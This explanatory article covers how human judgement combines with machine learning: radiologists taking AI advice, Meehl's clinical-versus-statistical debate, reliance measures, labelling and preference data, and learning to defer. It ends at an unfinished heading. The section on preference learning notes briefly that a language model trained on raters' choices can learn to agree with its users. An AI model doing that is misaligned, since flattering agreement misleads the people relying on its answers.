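# Combining human judgement with machine learning: trust, acceptance and reliance on AI advice

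## What it means to combine human judgement with a model

A machine-learning model uses past examples to make predictions about new cases. People supply and label the examples, and someone later decides what to do with the model's output. Research on combining human judgement with machine learning covers both stages and draws on psychology, economics, medicine and computer science. Much of it concerns AI advice, meaning a model's prediction, recommendation or answer, which a person may accept, change or reject.

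In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford's healthcare system from their chest X-rays. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some rounds they also saw a model's probabilities for various chest conditions, in others the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), in others both, and in others neither. For each condition, they moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether they recommended follow-up. The model, CheXpert, is an image classifier from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients and bases its predictions only on the X-ray.

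The radiologist's final decision is the most visible human judgement here, but several others come before it. Somebody had to label the training images. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) used another chest X-ray model as a decision aid. Radiologists had recorded that model's training labels during routine work, when they knew the patient's history and other test results, so the labels can include conclusions that nobody could have drawn from the image alone. Developers also choose what a model uses and reports. CheXpert reports on fourteen common findings, and it does not use clinical history, partly because privacy law makes patients' notes laborious to prepare as training data. A hospital or regulator then chooses whether the model, the radiologist, or the radiologist with the model's advice makes the decision. Most approved radiology products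 support a human reader and do not operate on their own.

Even the scoring of the experiment depended on human judgement. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues had five specialists assess each case and averaged their probability estimates. They counted a condition as present if the average exceeded one half.

By that standard the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, but showing them the clinical history did. The five specialists had also read the history, so some of the improvement from it may reflect closer agreement with people who had used the same notes. The radiologists did shift their probabilities towards the model's predictions. Seeing those predictions improved their diagnoses when the model was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, and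 the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Where the question came from

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before the term "machine learning" existed. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, set out the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" to mean whatever informal process a specialist uses to reach a forecast, and "statistical prediction" to mean a fixed rule that converts data about a person into a forecast, using the rates at which similar people had the outcome in the past. He asked which forecasts better, given the same data and a short list of possible outcomes, on questions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released or whether an applicant will succeed in law school.

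In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 facts about each man who came up for parole in Illinois as 0 or 1 and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the results. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one reoffended; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared his sum with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, who could answer "uncertain", whereas the sum gave a forecast for every man. The psychiatrists' forecasts that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the sum. Their forecasts of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the sum.

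By 1954 there were about 20 studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas, and by a later count the formula did at least as well as the clinician in every one. Later reviews had similar results. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000 and found that clinicians did substantially better in only a small minority. Recht reports that of the 48 comparisons Ægisdóttir and colleagues collected in 2006, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

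Recht argues that this outcome follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the contest. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 reoffend. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the man reoffends, 0 if he does not). Lower scores are better. Forecasting 0.3 for every man gives an average score of 0.21, the lowest that any single number can achieve, while forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25. For any group with matching records, the best forecast likewise depends only on the group's rate of reoffending, which a statistical rule estimates from past cases. A psychiatrist can beat the rule only by telling apart men whose records look the same, which requires information that the records lack.

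Meehl recognised that a person may know something the model does not. He gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Someone who knows about the leg will forecast better than an actuarial table. Meehl argued that one should still count how often people are right when they claim to have spotted a broken leg. In several of the comparisons available in 1954, clinicians had more information than the formula and still failed to beat it. So a person needs private information to add something to a good model, but having it does not guarantee that they will. The radiologists, for example, found the clinical history useful but still gained nothing on average from the model's predictions.

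Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and did not want to abolish them. Recht adds that statistical rules become outdated as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades even though they lose their value within years.

Expert systems, which dominated AI in the 1980s, were attempts to put an expert's own reasoning into a machine. A knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist and wrote down the answers as IF-THEN rules, which a program then applied to new cases. The program's conclusions were easy to trace, but the rules were hard to obtain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that experts frequently could not put into words the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and that turning what they did say into formal rules was slow and expensive. *Elenchus* (2026), which proposes building knowledge bases through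 dialogue, credits Edward Feigenbaum with identifying this "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" in 1977. The remedies it lists from the following decades include protocol analysis, in which the expert thinks aloud while working through a problem, and the repertory grid, in which the expert compares cases and names the features that set them apart.

Machine learning from labelled examples avoids much of this difficulty, because a radiologist can mark an X-ray as showing fluid in the lungs without explaining how she knows. However, the label does not record her reasons or whether she relied on the patient's notes. The difficulty has recently returned with language models, because their developers want experts' reasoning as well as their verdicts. *BC Protocol* (2026), a method for recording structured dialogues between two experts as training data, argues that knowledge engineering failed to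 scale in the 1980s because experts' implicit judgement was lost when it was translated into rules. Language models can learn from reasoning in ordinary prose, which removes the need for that translation but does not help when an expert cannot say why she is right.

Much of the vocabulary for how people use a system once it is built comes from aviation. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) traces today's terms to research on automation, which often studied pilots and their cockpit systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting it. The term "automation bias", the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, also comes from this research. Machine learning changed the kind of output people receive. An autopilot carries out a task that a pilot used to do, whereas a model that estimates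 a defendant's risk of reoffending makes a forecast. That forecast will sometimes be wrong even when the software works as intended, and the judge has to decide each time how much weight to give it.

### The judge-advisor design

To see whether advice changed someone's mind, an experimenter needs to know what the person thought beforehand. The judge-advisor design, which Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995 for advice between people, gets at this directly. "Judge" here means anyone who makes the decision. A typical trial runs as follows:

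1. The participant sees a problem, such as estimating the number of coins in a jar, and gives a first estimate: 100.
2. The participant sees the advice, from a person or a model: 140.
3. The participant may revise, and gives a final estimate: 120.
4. The experimenter compares the three numbers and, where a correct answer exists, checks whether the revision brought the participant closer to it.

The usual summary is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the participant moved:

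weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In this trial the weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20 / 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure also works for probabilities. A radiologist who starts at 30% for pneumonia, sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.2.

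Moving halfway toward the advice is a natural benchmark when the two parties are about equally good and make independent errors, because averaging then cancels some of those errors. People usually move less, about 30% to 40% of the way, even when the advice comes from other people. A low weight on AI advice therefore does not prove that people distrust machines in particular. To show that, an experiment has to present the same advice under two labels, human and algorithm, and compare the weights.

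The measure is undefined when the advice equals the participant's first estimate. When a participant moves away from the advice, the weight is negative, and researchers typically record it as zero, which raises the average. The average can also hide how individuals responded. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from ten people each moving halfway, or from five ignoring the advice and five adopting it fully. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined this in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, using more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied widely, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. A drop in the mean weight may therefore reflect more people refusing the advice or everyone moving a little less, and the two would call for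 different remedies.

### Relying too much and too little

The weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice, which is good only if the advice is good. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Eckhardt and colleagues explain that the judge-advisor design shows both when the decision is yes-or-no. A radiologist over-relies if she correctly calls a lung clear, then changes her answer after a false alarm from the model. She under-relies if she wrongly calls the lung clear and keeps her answer after a correct warning.

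If the radiologist gives no answer before seeing the advice, the experimenter can only count how often the final decision agrees with it. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since the radiologist might have made the same decision without the advice. Studies that count agreement can therefore report a different amount of over-reliance than studies that count how often people switch to the advice, even when the behaviour is the same. How best to measure appropriate reliance is a separate research topic.

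Acceptance, trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Acceptance is a person's willingness to use an AI system at all, which researchers usually measure as a stated intention or as uptake. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach one's goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's advice in a particular case. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts a risk-scoring system after a bad experience but still bases sentences on it, because there is no alternative or to shift responsibility.

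### What the expert knows and the lay user cannot check

A domain expert, someone trained in the task, often knows something that the model does not. For example, an opacity on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is more likely if the patient's notes mention a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. Experts may also know why a model performs well. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) points out that models can seem better at detecting a collapsed lung partly because some of the images already show a chest drain. Detecting the condition in those patients is of little use because they are already being treated. A radiologist who knows this has reason to trust the model's score less for an untreated patient.

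It is hard for an expert to work out how much of the evidence behind her own view is already reflected in the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief updating to their data and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by three. If the two were independent, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing and the odds should stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

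In the paper's theory, counting the same evidence twice is more dangerous than underweighting the AI, because it can leave a person worse off than if they had no advice. A person who only underweights the AI still gains from seeing its predictions, though less than they could.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment, where the AI gave qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities. The underweighting, at least, does not seem limited to one format of advice or to CheXpert, an image classifier that is now old.

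A lay user, someone without training in the task, has less to double-count. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot whether a landlord may keep the deposit. The tenant's first estimate is close to a guess, so it is sensible to move most or all of the way to the chatbot's answer if the chatbot is usually right about such things. But the tenant can't easily tell when it is wrong. They can judge the answer only by how fluent and sure it sounds, or by whether it is the one they hoped for, and neither is a reliable guide to the law.

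Whether someone is a specialist or a lay user depends more on the task than on the person, so a radiologist with a question about her tenancy is a lay user. Lay users can sometimes check the advice they get. Anyone can see whether a suggested repair stopped a tap dripping, and the radiologist could look up the statute or ask an adviser, though that would take time. Findings from an experiment on guessing the number of coins in a jar, where nobody has special knowledge, may therefore apply poorly to a specialist who has a patient's notes. Research on specialists may also be a poor guide to how people use advice when they have no independent way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

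## How experts and users shape a model while it is being built

A radiologist can contribute to a chest X-ray model by labelling images, writing rules or correcting the model's mistakes. If the model drafts reports, she can also say which of two drafts she prefers. These methods take different amounts of her time and record different parts of what she knows.

### Labels, rules and corrections

Labelling is the simplest way for an expert to shape a model. A radiologist labels each image, for example as "fluid in the lungs", and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions come close to her labels. She doesn't need to know anything about machine learning, but a model may need many thousands of labels, and a specialist's time is expensive.

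Active learning aims to use fewer labels. The model first trains on a small labelled set and makes predictions for the remaining images. An algorithm then picks the images whose labels should help most, often those to which the model gives a probability near 50%. The radiologist labels these, the model trains again, and the process repeats. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan point out that theoretical work treats the person as an "oracle" who supplies the true label, although real people make mistakes. People may make more mistakes on the cases that an algorithm selects. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts labelling texts agreed with one another 93% of the time where language models also agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. If a single model's uncertainty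 follows the same pattern, active learning reduces the number of labels needed, but the labels it collects are less reliable.

The same technique can help a system decide when to defer to an expert. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents a scheme that queries an expert on selected cases to learn where she tends to be wrong.

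An expert can also write rules that label many cases at once, an approach called weak supervision. Snorkel, a system that Stanford researchers described in 2017, uses short programs called labelling functions. A radiologist might write one that labels an X-ray "pneumonia" if its report contains that word, and another that labels it "clear" if the report says "no acute findings". Each function skips cases it doesn't cover. Many labels will be wrong, since a report may mention pneumonia only to rule it out. Snorkel estimates each function's accuracy from how often it agrees and disagrees with the others, and combines the labels into a probability for each image. A second model then learns to predict those probabilities from the images alone, so it can handle an X-ray that has no report. Expert systems also used hand-written rules, but those rules made the final decision. The rules in weak supervision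 can be rougher because they only produce training data.

In interactive machine learning, a person corrects a model, quickly sees the effect, and decides what to correct next. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described an early example, Crayons, in 2003. The user painted over parts of an image, marking skin in one colour and background in another. The program trained a classifier on the painted pixels and displayed the results for the whole image. The user then painted over the mistakes. Saleema Amershi and colleagues reviewed such systems in 2014 and argued that designers should study the users as well as the algorithms. People disliked being asked questions constantly, for instance, and often wanted to show a model how to behave instead of just marking its answers right or wrong.

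Some systems also let users correct the reasons behind a model's predictions, which Honeycutt and colleagues call explanatory interactive learning. If a model highlights a chest drain as evidence of a collapsed lung, a radiologist can mark the drain as irrelevant even though the diagnosis is right. An ordinary label would confirm the diagnosis without correcting the model's reliance on the drain.

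### Learning from preferences

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct reply that could serve as a label. Raters can still say which of two replies they prefer, and developers commonly convert these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference between them into a probability. Replies with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers train a separate "reward model" to assign scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. If raters favour replies that agree with them, the language model can learn to agree with its users.

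The formula treats disagreement among raters as noise around one shared scale. If 80% of choices favour A over B, A's fitted lead over B is ln 4, or about 1.39. The lead is the same whether every rater picks A four times out of five, or four fifths of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

### Combining raters of unequal skill

When several people label the same case, taking a majority vote wastes information if some raters are much more accurate than others. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and three raters make their errors independently. If an expert who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two lay raters who are each right 60% of the time say no, the majority vote is no, but yes has an 80% chance of being correct.

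The expert's yes is nine times as likely if the true answer is yes (90%) as if it is no (10%), so it multiplies the odds for yes by 9. Each lay rater's no is 1.5 times as likely if the true answer is no (60% against 40%), so it divides the odds by 1.5:

odds for yes = 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.8, so yes is the better answer even though the majority said no. It would take six such lay raters, all saying no, to outweigh the expert. The calculation depends heavily on the raters judging independently. If the second lay rater copied the first, the second no adds no information and the probability of yes rises to 0.86.

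In practice nobody knows the raters' accuracy in advance. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate it without an answer key, in a paper that used anaesthetists' assessments of patients as its example. Their method works like this:

1. Guess the true answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error.
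3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, using those error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Keeping the kinds of error separate is useful because a cautious radiologist who calls too many lungs diseased is still informative when she calls one clear. But the method estimates each rater's accuracy largely from how well their answers fit with the others', so if most raters share a misconception, one who knows better will look inaccurate. It also assumes that every case has one true answer.

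### When disagreement is information

Some disagreement between annotators comes from error or poor instructions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that people and language models agreed too little about evaluative language for their labels to train a reliable classifier. The guidelines didn't specify whether to count evaluations that a sentence only implies, and none of the human annotators were native English speakers. Clearer instructions might remove some of that disagreement.

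Looking at where raters disagree can help distinguish mistakes from useful information about the text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowd workers agreed relatively little on both easy and hard texts, whereas experts' agreement dropped only on the hard ones. Raters who disagree on everything are probably careless or untrained, but when raters who usually agree disagree about a particular text, the cause is more likely to be the text itself.

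Experts also agree less when the question is vague. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three experts rated 200 supportive conversations with ratings from crowd workers and language models. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings and experiences, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. Their median across all 21 questions was 0.58. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median agreement of 0.60 with the experts and was more reliable than the crowd workers. So a model can stand in for experts on this task, but on the vaguer questions the experts don't share a standard for it to match.

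Experts and lay raters can also prefer different outputs. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from top US graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short literary passages without knowing who wrote them. Trained writers and AI models had produced the passages, all in imitation of well-known authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the human prose (the odds ratio for choosing AI on writing quality was 0.13), while the general readers preferred the AI prose (1.82). The trained writers also agreed with each other about quality more than the general readers did (0.41 compared with 0.08).

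Low agreement among general readers may reflect differences in literary taste rather than carelessness. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compared several collections of ratings and found that lay readers favoured readable texts with rich sentence structure, while experts gave more weight to themes and emotional nuance. A reward model that learned mostly from general readers would favour the AI prose in Chakrabarty's experiment, and no one could tell from its scores that trained writers disliked it. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, so the trained writers weren't opposed to AI prose as such.

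Medicine has a similar problem with higher stakes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. The sample is tiny, but averaging the two groups' scores would be a mistake, because a patient needs an answer that is both correct and understandable.

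Keeping the experts' individual votes instead of a single verdict preserves some of their disagreement. If three physicians would refer a patient and two would wait, a majority vote gives the label "refer", while a label of 60% shows the split. Neither label explains why the two would wait, though they may have assumed that the patient had no fever.

### Physicians' rubrics

Developers can capture more of an expert's reasoning by having her write down what a good answer must contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well language models handle health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians across 60 countries. The rubrics award points for desirable features of a reply and subtract points for harmful ones. For a user who reports chest pain, a rubric might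 give 8 points for advising an ambulance, 4 for asking when the pain began, and −5 for suggesting exercise. A reply that advises an ambulance and also suggests exercise would then get 3 of the 12 available points. Developers can also use rubric scores as rewards in training.

Experts can disagree even when they apply written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether replies met particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for individual raters' habits would therefore settle few of these disputes.

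Missing information mattered more. When a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians filled the gaps with different assumptions. If so, adding the missing facts would help more than adding raters. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. With a median of two physicians per case, the data can't show whether a dissenter had a good reason or made a one-off mistake.

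GPT-4.1, the language model that applies the rubrics, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, 55% to 75% of the time. Models have done much worse at spotting what a medical answer leaves out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), model judges distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones at or slightly above chance. They flagged gaps that clinicians considered unimportant and missed others. Even with the judges set to catch 90% of target cases, clinicians would have had to review over 90% of the answers. HealthBench's grader may do better because physicians have already decided what it should check.

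### Letting the public write the rules

Developers can write a "constitution", a list of principles, to settle questions that medical training doesn't, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics or whether it should be blunt. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, a model chooses between replies using principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace some of those that human raters would otherwise make.

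Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on the principles. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements scoring above roughly 0.72. If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement passes. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.475 and it fails. But if the first group were twice as large as the second, 80% of all participants would support the failed statement, and it would pass an ordinary vote.

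The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. It matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

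*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support gives minorities more influence, but only if the software identifies them as a group. The researchers also kept considerable control. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, set the cut-off, and removed proposals they considered unsuitable, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Such limits are common in participatory AI. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers in the field and found that most consulted people about specific details without giving them power over key design decisions.

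In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave participants more say. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the charities were receiving 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited a total of 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get a donation, given facts such as travel time and local poverty. An algorithm then estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and choose whether those rules or the algorithm's estimates should represent them.

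Of the 15 people who chose between the learned model and their own rules, ten picked the learned model. One man kept his rules because he thought policy should follow from principles, although they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. The judgement people give can depend on how researchers ask for it, as it did for a staff member whose written rules favoured poorer areas but whose case-by-case choices favoured short journeys.

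For each donation, every participant's model ranks the charities, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three charities, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. If one model ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, b wins with 3 points. When tested on records of past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

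### Whether taking part leads to acceptance

The participants in the food project said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer and more trustworthy. However, they had volunteered, many had worked with the researchers for months, and there was no comparison group of people who judged the algorithm without helping to build it. Taking part also made one volunteer trust the organisation less, because she saw that the staff gave little weight to her own priorities, poverty and food access, though she still trusted the algorithm.

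Controlled experiments give little support to the idea that people trust a model more when they help correct it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who gave feedback to a simulated image-recognition system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy improved. They suspected that fixing errors made the errors more memorable.

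Their 2026 paper weakens that result. In its first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system that looked for faces in photographs. Some only marked its answers right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Only some believed the system was learning from them. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on trust, although the abstract still says feedback lowered it. The experiment also reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, some participants corrected the words a text classifier relied on, and Honeycutt and colleagues again found no significant effect on trust. None of the three systems used the feedback, and all stayed 80% accurate, so these experiments can't show how people react when their corrections visibly improve a model. Letting people adjust a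 finished algorithm's output is a different intervention, and it can make them more willing to use the algorithm.

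## Deciding which cases go to the model and which to the expert

In the chest X-ray experiment, the model's predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses when the model was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. A hospital could respond by letting the model decide some cases alone and having a radiologist read the rest without its help. When a system passes a case to a human expert instead of answering it, this is called deferral.

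When a model only gives advice, the radiologist sees every case and can override it. Deferral instead assigns each case to either the model or the radiologist. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) recommends deferral as a way to avoid over-reliance, since a radiologist can't follow a wrong suggestion that she never sees. But she also can't correct the model on the cases it decides. If the notes for one of those cases contain a fact that overturns the usual forecast, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, nobody will read it.

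An older technique, rejection at a fixed threshold, also lets a model decline to answer. The model answers only when its highest probability is above a set value, such as 0.75. This threshold does not depend on who receives the rejected cases or how accurately that person decides them. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on learning to defer, proposed training the model to make the whole system accurate, including the person's decisions.

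### The optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. A classifier h assigns a label to each case x. A rejector r outputs 0 to keep the case or 1 to defer it. If y is the true label and m is the expert's answer, the system loss is:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

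Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases, so the loss is the share of cases the system gets wrong. If the model keeps 70 of 100 X-rays and misreads 5 of them, and the radiologist misreads 4 of the other 30, the loss is 9/100, or 0.09. The loss doesn't depend on how many of those 30 the model would have misread.

To minimise this loss, the classifier should choose the most probable label, and the rejector should defer when:

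highest class probability given x ≤ probability that the expert is right given x

This optimal rule can give different results from a fixed threshold of 0.75. If the model gives its best label a probability of 0.80 and the expert has a 0.85 chance of being right, the optimal rule defers to the expert and the threshold doesn't. Deferring lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 15%. If the model is at 0.60 and the expert at 0.50, the threshold defers and the optimal rule doesn't. Deferring then raises the chance of an error from 40% to 50%. A threshold of 0.75 is optimal only if the expert is right 75% of the time on every kind of case.

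The probabilities must be accurate, and the rejector has to estimate the expert's chance of being right from x alone. It receives the X-ray but not the patient's notes. It can therefore learn that radiologists do well on a certain kind of image, but not that this patient's notes settle the question.

### Training the two parts together

Training algorithms improve a model through many small adjustments. Most of these change no decisions, so counting errors gives the algorithm little guidance. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, which treats deferral as an extra class. A model that sorts X-rays into "clear" and "pneumonia" also outputs a score for "defer", and the three scores sum to 1. On every training case, the loss falls as the score for the true label rises. If the expert got that case right, the loss also falls as the score for "defer" rises.

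With enough data and a flexible enough model, each score ends up proportional to the probability it stands for. Suppose an X-ray has an 80% chance of being clear and a 20% chance of showing pneumonia, and the expert has an 85% chance of reading it correctly. These probabilities add up to 1.85, and dividing each by that total gives scores of 0.43 for "clear", 0.11 for "pneumonia" and 0.46 for "defer", so "defer" scores highest, as the optimal rule requires.

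One seemingly simpler approach is to train the most accurate classifier possible, then train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. This also reaches the optimal rule if both models are flexible enough. But a limited classifier can't fit everything, and if it is trained without regard to the expert, it may use its capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the classifier can only draw a straight line between two classes. The cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one, where no straight line separates the classes. A line fitted to all the data works poorly in both groups, while a line fitted only to the smaller group can do well there and leave the rest to the expert.

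In 200 simulations of this kind, a version of their loss that ignored the true label wherever the expert was right beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. The unmodified loss matched separate training. Another test used 2,000 training images of everyday photographs and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories. There, the unmodified loss reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for separate training. On offensive tweets the two methods performed about equally, so the benefit of joint training depends on how limited the data and the model are.

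The tweets also showed that a combined system can be less fair than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone, 3 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, and 45 for the separately trained system that combined them. Joint training didn't significantly reduce the 45-point gap.

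The 2020 loss also has faults. Mozannar and colleagues built a simple case in which one straight line could divide the cases between the expert and the model, and a second could classify the model's cases, with no errors. None of the earlier methods they tested found a good pair of lines. They proved that no efficient algorithm can find such a pair in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They offered an exact method for moderately sized problems and a new surrogate loss for larger ones.

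### CoDoC and medical images

Joint training is often impractical in medicine, because regulators approve a diagnostic model in a fixed form and its maker may not share the code. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes and tests CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, but not the image.

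CoDoC uses these records to estimate how the model and the clinicians compare at each score. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because a small dataset contains few cancers. It typically accepts the model's decision at very low and very high scores and defers to the clinicians in between. A hospital can set how much weight to give sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system catches) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

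The largest breast cancer test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom turned out to have cancer. In Britain, two readers interpret each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC deferred to this whole procedure, it matched the readers' cancer detection rate while reducing recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per thousand women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

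A different setting raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%, while specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. This counted as equivalent specificity because the paper's margin was five percentage points, but a one-point drop means ten more false alarms for every thousand healthy women screened.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with five commercial models that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the models and didn't improve for the other two, which were the most accurate. To see whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even with this unfair advantage, the two most accurate models barely improved. Radiologists may still have caught some of those models' errors, but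 the scores couldn't be used to identify which cases to send them.

CoDoC also worked with British readers whose opinions it hadn't trained on, improving sensitivity, specificity or both for each of them. But all these results come from replaying old decisions. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" in their Google DeepMind post, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, and note that none of it took place in a clinic. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

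### Choosing among several experts

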